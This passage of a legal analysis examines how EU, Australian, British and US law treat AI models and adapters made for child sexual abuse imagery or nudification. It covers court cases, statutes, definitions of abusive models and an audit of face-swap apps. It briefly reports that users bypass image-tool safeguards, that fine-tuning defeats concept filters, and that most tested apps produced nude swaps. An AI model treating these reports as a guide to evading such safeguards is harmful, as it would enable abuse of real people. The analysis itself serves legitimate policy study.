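The AI Act has no equivalent of a possession offence, even for a model made solely to depict child sexual abuse, because storing a system does not count as placing it on the market, putting it into service or using it.

The rule on use covers a deployer, the AI Act's term for a person or organisation using a system, only if the deployer's purpose is to generate the prohibited material. Recital 12 excludes accidental output and the use of a poorly protected system for lawful work. Someone who deliberately gets round the safeguards of a lawful system breaks the rule.

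But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using a system in a "personal non-professional activity". A man who uses his own laptop to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph is therefore probably not a deployer. The definition mainly separates work from private life, although a regulator could make the fair moral point that abusing another person is not purely personal. The ban on use is more likely to affect a nudification website built on another company's model, or a person who regularly sells the images.

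The Act could apply to a home user in one other way. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a person who assembles a base model and an adapter into a working program might have put a new system into service. But the Act was designed for businesses, and its terms fit private offenders badly. It defines a provider as someone who puts a system into service under their own name or trademark, which is an odd description of someone running a program alone at home.

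National criminal law has to cover these people instead. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to punish those who make fake sexual images of someone and then share them publicly without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Countries have until June 2027 to comply. They may also punish people who keep the images private, but the directive does not require it.

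### Fines and supervision

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Cuatrecasas notes that the 2026 changes extend the lower maximum to slightly larger companies.

The maximum fine is €140 million for a large company with a turnover of €2 billion, but only €35,000 for a small nudification website with a turnover of €500,000. The website's owner might treat that as a business expense. The rule exists to keep fines from destroying ordinary small firms, but it works badly for a firm whose only product is illegal. An order to take the service off the market may be more useful than the fine.

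National authorities enforce most of the Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that are part of a very large online platform. The Office would usually handle a chatbot like Grok, while a national authority would handle a small undressing website.

The regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so a fine does not rule out prosecution. But it requires countries to respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct.

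### The revised directive on child sexual abuse

The revised directive would cover some of the private offenders whom the AI Act misses. A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, so prosecutors cannot charge anyone under it until their country has passed a law implementing it. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 22 June 2026.

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who led the Parliament's negotiations, writes in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online* (2026) that the new offence "targets intent and design" and does not criminalise general-purpose or open AI technology. Anyone who designs or distributes a system intended to generate CSAM would face criminal liability in every member state. *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*, a summary of the Commission's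 statement by the university documentation centre CDE Almería, similarly refers to systems "specifically designed or adapted" for this purpose.

The directive is therefore closer to section 46A than to the AI Act ban. A hobbyist who makes a system for generating abuse imagery and gives it away would commit the directive's offence, even though the AI Act might not apply to them. The offence would not cover a company that releases a carelessly designed general image editor, although the company might break the AI Act.

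Published accounts differ on whether the new crimes include possessing such programs. The Star's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, includes both acquiring and possessing them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026) lists only design, adaptation, distribution and supply for AI systems, and mentions possession only for images and abuse manuals. The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*, which cites the Council, also omits possession of AI systems, as does Lenaers.

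AFP may have included a detail that the others omitted, since short announcements often leave out lesser offences. But the negotiator and the charity both had good reason to mention a ban on possession if they had won one, and the charity has campaigned for one. AFP's description of the penalty as "up to two years" is probably imprecise, because EU directives normally set a minimum for the maximum sentence. For example, members proposed in the European Parliament's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* that the maximum for possessing CSAM should be at least two years, so a country could set its maximum at two years or five, but not one.

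It is therefore safer to treat possession as unsettled until the EU publishes the final text. Member states can ban it either way, because the directive sets only minimum rules. If the final text leaves possession out, keeping an abusive model could be legal in one EU country and punishable by prison in another.

The term "AI system" could again cause disputes. If the directive uses the AI Act's definition, someone who shares only an adapter could argue that it is not a system. The word "adapting" should make it easier to convict the person who trained the adapter, because training it adapts a base model to produce abuse imagery, but it would help less against someone who only shares the file. National lawmakers could avoid the dispute by copying the British approach and covering any electronic information made to help create CSAM.

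Formal adoption has been slow. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-protection groups, warned on the day of the agreement that technical work on the text would continue for months. BILL's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, an automated tracker of EU legislation, records that the responsible parliamentary committee approved the agreement on 4 November 2026. In late November, the tracker still listed formal adoption by Parliament and the Council as pending.

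### Australia

Australian federal law already treats realistic AI images of children as child abuse material, because its definition includes a representation of a person who appears to be under eighteen. Using the internet to access or share such material carries a maximum sentence of fifteen years. Since 2020, it has also been a crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, to create, develop or run an electronic service intending that people use it for child abuse material offences. This could apply to the operator of a website that generates abuse images on request. Because a file on a laptop is not a service, the offence is much harder to apply to someone who only has the weights.

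In July 2025 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to fill this gap. The bill would make it an offence to use the internet or a phone network to download, access or supply technology designed to create child abuse material. A second offence would cover collecting or distributing data to train such technology. Each offence would carry up to fifteen years in prison. Police, intelligence agencies and others with express authorisation would have a defence.

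Chaney's bill goes further than the AI Act because it would punish an individual for downloading a model, even for private use. The offence depends on how the person obtained the file, not on possession alone, so someone who received an adapter on a memory stick might not commit it. The bill takes this form because the federal parliament has no general power over crime and usually relies on its power over communications. State laws cover possession of abuse images more directly, and Victoria and Queensland also punish people who run websites used to trade them.

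Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. Bills from members outside the government rarely become law in Australia unless ministers support them or introduce their own version.

The Australian government has put more emphasis on nudification tools. In September 2025 the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced plans to restrict access to them and to make technology platforms responsible for blocking them. Wells said the rules should not interfere with legitimate services that rely on consent. The announcement did not itself create an offence, and it targeted platforms more than people who have a model at home.

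Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can already act against some of these services. Industry standards in force since December 2024 require certain AI services to reduce the risk that people will use them to make child abuse material, and breaches carry civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In September 2025 the commissioner formally warned a British company whose undressing websites were receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company blocked Australian users within about three months, before any court had imposed a penalty. A similar warning would have had no effect on Australians running a downloaded undressing model themselves.

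## Free speech limits and nudification laws in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", a limit that British, European and Australian lawmakers largely do not face. Courts strike down statutes that violate it, and they count pictures, films and some computer code as speech. Whether a legislature could punish people for having or sharing abusive weights therefore depends on whether the Constitution protects the images a model makes, and on whether the weights themselves are speech.

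### From Stanley to Free Speech Coalition

The First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Under the test used since 1973, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a "prurient" interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

In Stanley v Georgia (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films that police had found in his house. It accepted that Georgia could regulate obscenity in public, but not that the state could control what a man watched at home to protect his mind. Later rulings kept this right narrow, so a person may keep obscene films at home but has no right to buy them, import them or carry them across state lines.

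New York v Ferber (1982) created a separate rule for sexual images of children. Ferber was convicted of selling two films of young boys to an undercover officer, under a state law that did not require the films to be obscene. The Supreme Court upheld the law because making such films harms children, the films are a lasting record of the abuse, selling them gives people a motive to make more, and they have almost no value as expression. Eight years later, Osborne v Ohio extended the rule to photographs kept at home. The Court distinguished Stanley because Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures, not to control what Osborne thought.

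Ashcroft v Free Speech Coalition (2002) concerned images made without any child. A 1996 federal law had banned pictures that appeared to show a minor in sexual conduct, whether or not they were obscene. The government argued that abusers could use such pictures to seduce children, that the pictures encouraged viewers to offend, that they sustained the market for real abuse images, and that prosecutors would struggle to tell them apart from real ones. The Court rejected all four arguments. It found only a remote connection between the pictures and later abuse, and said the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

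The Court did not rule on "morphed" pictures, which alter an innocent photograph of a real child to make it sexual, but it said they were closer to the images in Ferber. Several federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for such pictures. Congress responded to the ruling in 2003 with a narrower law, which covers invented children only if the image is obscene.

### United States v Anderegg

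Prosecutors applied the 2003 law to AI-generated images in the case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Judge Lee (2026) sets out the government's allegations in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram account had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images, and investigators traced the account to Anderegg. He had allegedly installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and generated hundreds of realistic images of young children. The government concedes that none of the images shows a real child.

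Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with sending them to a minor. None of the four charges concerns the altered model that generated the images.

In 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge because Stanley protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal. The other three charges remain.

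The full opinion in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (LAW.co, 2026) first addresses two government arguments that *Stanley* did not apply. The government said Anderegg's possession involved interstate commerce, because his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the program from the internet. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also said *Stanley* covered only obscene material about adults, but the judges held that the ruling depended on the privacy of the home, not the subject of the films.

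The government then offered much the same four justifications for the ban that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. That ruling had left room for proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the appeals judges found that the government had merely restated its old arguments. The judges also looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. They had misgivings about applying the 2002 ruling to current image models but said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

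Judge Lee and one colleague wrote a separate opinion that is more relevant to model weights. They noted that researchers had found abuse images in a major training set, so demand for AI-generated images might increase demand for real abuse images to train on. That would bring the case closer to Osborne. The government had not raised this argument, and the court had no evidence on which to assess it. The argument is stronger against someone who trains an adapter on abuse images than against someone who uses an ordinary base model, because the base model's maker has usually already collected its training images.

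The *Anderegg* decision binds courts in only three states, and it covers only possession at home. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (reproduced by Counsel Stack), the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children. The two decisions are compatible because receiving an image is a different act from possessing one. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, Calvert (2026) argues that *Anderegg* shows that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

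A person in Wisconsin may therefore have a right to keep an obscene generated image even though he had no right to download it. A legislature worried about Stanley could apply the same distinction to weights by banning people from obtaining them online but not from keeping them, much as Kate Chaney's bill in Australia would.

### Whether weights are speech

In the 1990s, courts first had to decide whether software is speech, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expression, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on it. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and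 the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In Junger v Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that the government could still regulate what the code does, and sent the case back to the lower court.

Universal City Studios v Corley (2001) reached the opposite result. Eric Corley's magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios sued under copyright rules on devices that break such protection. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech, even in the form that only a computer can readily use. But it upheld an order to take the program down because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not anything it communicated to a reader.

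Weights are a weaker candidate for protection than any of these programs. Nobody wrote them line by line, and a person would learn little about making images from reading 2.6 billion numbers. Researchers do study them, as Africa and colleagues did with adapters, but people exchange adapters mainly to run them. A court that followed Junger might find that weights involve too little communication between people to count as speech, while one that followed Corley might assume they are speech and then ask whether the law regulates only their function.

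The files for 3D-printed guns are a closer comparison, since a machine reads the file and produces the harmful thing. In 2013 the company Defense Distributed posted files for a plastic pistol, and it sued after the State Department told it to take them down under the export rules. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules during the lawsuit because of the risk to national security, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. The government settled in 2018, but a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement, mainly because officials had not followed the required procedure. That same year, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers. A federal judge dismissed the company's challenge to that law in 2023.

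These cases suggest that a state can restrict a file because of what it makes. But pictures are speech, unlike printed guns, so a state that bans a model because its pictures are offensive is indirectly regulating expression. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1983, when it struck down Minnesota's special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. A company challenging a ban on image tools could therefore argue that the ban burdens the speech people make with those tools, whether or not model weights are themselves speech.

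In April 2026 xAI, which makes Grok, asked a federal court to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. According to Even Keel News (2026), a victory could establish that developing a model is protected speech. That would also help a hobbyist charged over an adapter, though not much if the adapter produced only illegal output.

### A ban on possession and a ban on supply

If an American state copied section 46A, the British offence on CSA image-generators, a court would probably first ask whether the law was content-based, meaning that it applied because of the subject or message of the speech. Such a law normally survives only if the state proves that it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A law aimed at function, like the one in Corley, faces an easier test, which requires it to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas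 without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

A ban on models "made to depict child sexual abuse" defines them by what their images show, so it is hard to describe as purely functional. This matters less if the Constitution does not protect the images. It does not protect images of real abuse or, outside the home, obscene images, and it gives little or no protection to morphed pictures of real children. A state could therefore limit its ban to models made to produce images in these categories.

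Section 46A is wider than that because it covers a model made to produce any indecent picture of an invented child. The Supreme Court held in *Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that Americans have a right to make and share such pictures if they are not obscene. The Court was concerned that the law before it could cover films about teenage sexuality, such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. A person can challenge a statute as "overbroad" if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately prohibit. A ban on any model *capable* of producing abuse imagery would be far more vulnerable to this challenge, because it would cover ordinary base models.

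Distribution is easier to punish than possession. The First Amendment does not protect speech that is integral to a crime, such as an agreement to fix prices or an offer to sell CSAM. Prosecutors could use this exception against a person who sends an abusive adapter to someone who wants to make illegal images with it. In Rice v Paladin (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended murderers to use the book. A supplier of adapters will rarely admit to such an intention, but an advertisement on an abuse forum could prove it.

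The exception for speech integral to criminal conduct fits possession badly. A man who has downloaded an adapter but never loaded it has not committed a further crime to which the file could be integral. The state could argue that the adapter is a tool for producing obscene images, which is a federal crime even at home. He could answer that Free Speech Coalition rejected bans based on the chance of an unlawful act at some indefinite future time. The state would have a better case if the adapter reproduced a real child's likeness, because it could then rely on the harm to that child, as in Osborne.

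A defendant might also cite Stanley, particularly if the adapter made only obscene pictures of invented children. But Stanley protects reading and watching at home, and the court expressly left governments free to ban possession of narcotics, firearms and stolen goods. Because people use weights to make images rather than look at the weights themselves, a judge could accept Anderegg in full and still uphold a conviction for possessing an abusive adapter. The defendant could respond that banning the adapter defeats the right, since it stops people from having pictures they may lawfully keep. No American appeals court appears to have chosen between these arguments.

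Vagueness is a separate objection. Ordinary people must be able to understand what a criminal law prohibits, and the law must not leave police free to decide case by case. "Specifically designed to create CSAM" is clear enough for an adapter that someone trained on abuse images, but much less clear for a merged model. Requiring proof that the defendant knew what the file was for helps, because someone who knew has less reason to claim unfair surprise.

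American courts would probably require proof of knowledge. In Smith v California (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction under a law that did not require him to know that a book was obscene, because such a law would lead booksellers to stock only what they had inspected. The same reasoning applies to a hub with a million models. In 2002 the Court also said that making defendants prove their images were lawful raised serious constitutional difficulties. The reverse burden in section 46A would therefore be one of the hardest parts of the British offence to adopt in the United States.

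The constitutional argument for punishing possession is weaker still for models that undress adults. State supreme courts, including Minnesota's in 2020, have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, mainly because sharing them harms privacy. Those laws punish showing the images to other people, but a ban on possessing an undressing model would also apply to someone who used it only on pictures of himself.

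### What American statutes cover now

The main federal statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers intimate images but not the tools that make them. The Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the person depicted is an adult and three if the person is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A woman who finds a model adapter trained on her face on a sharing hub cannot use this procedure to have it removed, because the adapter is not an intimate image.

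| Law or bill | Conduct covered | Does it cover merely keeping a model? |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal, 2025) | Publishing intimate images, or threatening to; failing to remove them on request | No |
| DEFIANCE Act (federal bill) | Making, sharing or requesting sexual deepfakes, or holding them in order to share them | No |
| Tennessee (2025) | Knowingly producing, distributing or possessing software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM | Yes |
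| Texas (in force since January 2026) | Developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes | No |
| California (in force since January 2026) | Running a sexual deepfake service, or knowingly helping one to operate | No |
| Minnesota (2026, on hold) | Letting users undress people in images through a service or program; advertising one | No |

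Tennessee's law is the nearest American equivalent to section 46A. It avoids the problem in Smith by requiring knowledge, and the words "specifically designed" exclude ordinary base models. It would be more vulnerable to challenge if a court read it to cover software for images that are neither obscene nor of real children. Texas requires the sole intent to produce illegal material, which protects general developers but gives the maker of an abusive model an obvious defence if the model also produces lawful pictures. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas rule, through civil penalties.

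In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 360,000 posts and comments on two large forums from June to November 2025 to learn how people get the tools to make these images. On one forum, promoters sent curious users to commercial undressing apps and earned commissions through referral links. On the other, experienced users disliked paid apps and taught newcomers to run models at home, sharing adapters through file-transfer services and private messages. Many of them knew about the new laws and were unconcerned. The researchers conclude that American law holds people who post the images and platforms that host them responsible, but not most of the people who supply the means to make them.

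The bills before Congress in 2026 would not change this much. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue for $150,000, or $250,000 where the deepfake is tied to assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed it on 13 January, but the House had still not voted in late November, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. Another bill, described in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed.

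The version of the NO FAKES Act that senators introduced in 2025, a related proposal, came closer to covering weights. It would have made people liable for distributing a product designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of a specific person, which fairly describes many likeness adapters. In November 2026 three senators questioned technology companies about undressing apps in app stores and advertisements, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026).

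### Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge

Minnesota passed the first state law to ban nudification technology outright. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as part of a shift from punishing individuals to restricting tools. Pennsylvania legislators have been working on their own bill, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *‘Nudification’ apps have states ‘scrambling’ to hold big tech accountable* (2026).

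The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting users "access, download, or use" it to nudify an image. Nudifying means showing an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, so realistically that a reasonable viewer would believe it belonged to that person. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a service used unlawfully 100 times could in theory owe $50 million, far more than a small website could owe under the EU's AI Act.

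Because the law uses the word "download", it could cover a person who posts an undressing program for others to run at home. The law exempts tools that require the user's "technical skill", defined as substantial skill and judgement in directing the output. This exemption clearly protects ordinary photo editors, in which the user has to paint the body. It probably does not protect a model that produces the image after one instruction, even if the model was difficult to install. An adapter with no program around it is a harder case, since the law does not mention models or weights.

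Unlike the British and EU rules, the Minnesota law makes no exception for consent, so a service that verified that everyone depicted had consented would still break it. The law is also unclear on whether a company "allows" nudification when a user gets past a filter that normally works. Both points make the law easier to attack as overbroad or vague.

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it was an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied that xAI had conceded the state's compelling interest in blocking this imagery, and that a company attacking a whole law before anyone has enforced it must show more than a few doubtful applications. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

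On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes this mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. The judge also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted by the attorney general's office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

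The Eighth Circuit disagreed on 2 October and put Minnesota's law on hold during the appeal, as Reuters reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges may have thought the law was probably unconstitutional, or may only have wanted to prevent enforcement until they had heard the case. xAI says its image tool has rigorous protections against undressing real people, and it has begun suing users who it says bypassed them.

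### The San Francisco suit

San Francisco had already taken undressing websites to court without a law on nudification tools. In August 2024 the city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most popular sites, which had together received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets certain government lawyers sue a business for practices that break other laws. The city cited state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, non-consensual intimate images and CSAM. It asked for an order closing the sites and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

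By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. One operator, Briver, settled for $100,000 and agreed to a permanent ban on running such a site. That sum equals the maximum penalty for only 40 violations, so the closures probably mattered more than the money. But operators can reopen under another name, and some defendants were abroad.

The suit avoided much of the constitutional difficulty because it concerned businesses that advertised tools to nudify images of women without their consent, and the First Amendment gives little protection to advertising for illegal acts. The same legal basis would be much less useful against a hobbyist who posts a nudification model for free, because the hobbyist may have no business practice to challenge. It could not be used against a person who only keeps such a model at home.

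## Deciding which models count as made for abuse

San Francisco's lawyers could tell what the undressing websites were for because the operators advertised it. A weights file may have a vague name and an anonymous maker, leaving a prosecutor with little evidence of its purpose beyond the file itself and the computer it was found on. Any ban on abusive models therefore needs a definition that separates them from ordinary ones.

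The definition can depend on the maker's purpose, on what a reasonable person would conclude from the circumstances, on what the model can produce, or on whether it lacks safeguards. All four definitions cover an image editor built to undress people, but they treat a general base model very differently.

### Four definitions

Section 46A, the British offence on CSA image-generators, depends on the maker's purpose. This protects the developers of general models, whatever some users do with them, but a maker can disguise an abusive purpose with a harmless label. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 4,216 working links to adapted models that circulated on an anonymous forum where people request and post fake nudes. The publishers had described only 1,451 of these models as explicit. Some of the others may have been ordinary style adapters, but the labels do not show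 which. If courts relied mainly on what makers wrote about their models, many abusive models with harmless labels would fall outside the offence.

Section 66I, the offence on undressing tools, uses the reasonable person's view instead. It would easily cover the nudification websites that Gibson and colleagues examined, nearly all of which specialised in undressing women. The test works well for supply because a supplier has to present the model to other people. It would work less well for possession, because a man with an unlabelled file on his laptop has not presented it to anyone. A jury would have to rely on his searches, messages and other files, which are better evidence of what he planned to do than of what the model is, so the offence would come close to possession with intent.

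A definition based on capability covers far too many models, although it seems more objective because investigators can test what a model produces. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, trained image models on collections from which software had removed most pictures of children. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the models on images of a child wearing glasses, a harmless substitute for abuse imagery. The filtered models still produced the substitute within about a dozen tries, and fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed most of the remaining difficulty.

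The researchers also fine-tuned a model on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model's original training. The model learned to draw the character, so even a perfect filter would not have kept the concept out permanently. Almost every open image model is "capable" of producing abuse imagery if the term includes what a model could do after someone adapts it. 
Limiting the term to what a model can do unaltered would still cover some popular base models, and would miss adapters, which produce nothing on their own.

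The EU's AI Act partly uses the fourth definition, since it bans some systems that lack reasonable safeguards. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones argued for a similar approach, in which providers would check before releasing a model whether it could generate CSAM, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The minister, Lord Hanson, had earlier said that this would burden the police and Ofcom and duplicate the Online Safety Act. Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, asked what standard the checks would have to meet and what would happen if a company did them badly.

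Lord Davies's questions are harder to answer for a criminal offence than for a regulator's rule. A regulator can publish detailed standards, change them as technology improves and order a company to fix its product. Someone who downloads a model usually cannot tell what tests its developer ran, so it would be unfair to imprison them because the tests were inadequate. Safeguards can also make a model worse at lawful tasks. One of the filtered models that Creţu and colleagues trained was worse at drawing playgrounds, apparently because most playground pictures in its training data had contained children.

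### Seven files under each definition

The table applies the four definitions to seven files. Here, a model counts as abusive if it is for making CSAM or NCII, and the table assumes the teenager is a real fifteen-year-old. The answers are about each definition in general, not any particular statute.

| File | Maker's purpose | Reasonable person's view | Capability | Missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
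| Adapter of a real teenager, trained on ordinary photographs | Only if the maker wanted sexual images | Depends on how and where someone shares it | Only with other files | Depends on the program that runs it |
| Adapter for explicit images of fictional adults | No | No | Often, with a base model | Yes, if the program does not block children or real people |
| Editor tuned to undress people | Yes, unless built only for consenting adults | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it checks age and consent |
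| Merge of the teenager adapter and the explicit adapter | Yes, if the maker knew what both contained | Yes, if the contents are apparent | Yes | Yes |
| Base model released without filters | No | No, unless the supplier promotes it for abuse | Often | Yes |
| Language model with refusals removed | No | No | It writes text, but could help someone write prompts | No, if the ban covers only images |
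| Workflow file that joins lawful parts | Depends on the parts | Depends on the parts and the description | Not on its own | Depends on the assembled program |

The definitions differ most on the base model. Its developer may have wanted to help illustrators and left out filters because users can remove them anyway. The first two definitions would clear the developer, while the other two would often count the model as made for abuse.

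### Likeness adapters and merges

A parent might train an adapter on the teenager's photographs to make birthday cards, and a classmate might train an identical one to make sexual images. Creţu and colleagues note that the photographs can be ordinary, legal pictures without nudity that the child or a relative has put online. Investigators therefore cannot tell the parent's file from the classmate's by examining the weights. They would need other evidence, such as the prompts saved with the file or messages in which the maker discussed it.

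The maker's purpose is a better basis for a criminal offence than the absence of a guardian's consent, although it will sometimes let a guilty person go free for lack of proof. Banning every adapter that reproduces a real child without a guardian's consent would avoid this problem, but it would also criminalise many harmless family projects and school films, and it would not help a child whose guardian is the abuser.

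An adapter made for explicit images of fictional adults has a lawful purpose in many countries. Because image models can combine separate concepts, someone might also use it to help produce abuse imagery, so a law based on what a model can do would often cover it. An adapter is harder to classify when its maker says the characters are adults but they look much younger in its output. Raters in a study by Creţu and colleagues did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child. The maker's choice of training pictures and captions would be better evidence of the adapter's purpose than a single disputed image.

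Merging the teenager's adapter with the explicit one changes whether the result counts as made for abuse. Each file may have been lawful on its own, but the merged file can place a real child in sexual scenes, and it is very hard to think of an innocent reason for making it. Investigators who checked the original files separately could find nothing illegal.

The same kind of merge can be lawful if the person depicted is a consenting adult. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reports interviews with two sex workers who wanted to use AI to make more pictures of themselves, although the tools they tried did not depict them accurately. A merge of a likeness adapter and an explicit adapter would suit that purpose. Whether the merge is abusive depends on the depicted person's age and consent, which the weights do not record.

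A sensible rule would judge what files do together, but only if the defendant has brought them together or clearly plans to. Otherwise, every likeness adapter would be suspect because an explicit adapter exists somewhere online. The rule would cover someone who merges the birthday-card adapter with the explicit one, but not a parent who has only the birthday-card adapter.

### Workflow files and editors

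A workflow file, usually a small text file, lists the models for image software to load, the order in which to use them and the settings for each. It contains no weights, so anyone who opens it still has to obtain the models. Both British offences could still cover it, because they include electronic information that someone made to help create the prohibited images.

The same workflow can serve many purposes, which makes classification difficult. An online shop might use one to show a jacket on different customers, and someone else could replace the clothing model with one that removes clothes. Cui and colleagues found links on the forum to two guides for making images or videos, one about sexual images of real people and the other a general tutorial for a video model. They note that the general method also works for nudification. A ban that covered the tutorial for this reason would also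 cover a great deal of ordinary technical writing.

A fairer test would treat a workflow file as abusive only if the combination it sets up has no plausible lawful use. A workflow that loads the teenager's adapter together with the explicit one meets that test. The person who wrote a general workflow should not be liable if someone else later adds those adapters to it.

An image-editing model fine-tuned to undress people is much easier to classify, because its maker adapted it for that task. The main dispute is about whether the people in the images consented, which a hosted service can check but someone who publishes the weights cannot.

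General models also account for much of the harm, which limits what any definition aimed at specialised files can achieve. Cui and colleagues used software to estimate which models had produced the sexual videos on the forum, and attributed 66.5% of them to a single general video model. Its developers had said they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data. The videos may have come from fine-tuned versions, since the software identified only the model family. But making such a video often takes just one photograph of the target, without an adapter trained on that person.

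Of the 1,451 explicit models, 864 were adapters of specific people. Nearly all of the adapters whose subjects the researchers could identify depicted female celebrities, but about 56% of the sexual images and videos on the forum showed people who were not celebrities. A law aimed only at adapters of specific people would therefore do little for many of the classmates, colleagues and former partners whom users target.

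### The audit of face-swap apps

Face-swap apps are a good test of the four definitions because their makers sell them for jokes and film scenes, not for nudity. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and collected 210 apps from each. They could test only 155 of the 420. Of the rest, 82 had no face-swap feature, 50 let users put faces only into pictures the developer supplied, and others had disappeared from the store or did not work.

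The researchers tried to use each app to put a clothed person's face onto a nude adult body. They used AI-generated pictures so that no real person appeared in the results. The four pairs of pictures showed a light-skinned woman, a light-skinned man, a dark-skinned woman and a dark-skinned man. The researchers classed an app as unsafe if it completed all four swaps, partially safe if it completed some, and safe if it blocked them all.

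| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Partially safe | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Safe | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

The difference between the stores was statistically significant. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy may explain it, because Google requires apps with generative AI to block restricted content, while Apple had no specific rule. Most of the Google apps still failed, so a written rule without regular testing is not enough.

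None of the app store descriptions mentioned nudification. Neither an app's description, its popularity nor its terms of service predicted whether it was safe. Of the 109 unsafe apps, 36 had terms that prohibited sexually explicit content but did not enforce them in the test. Some apps generated explicit pictures after displaying a warning against them.

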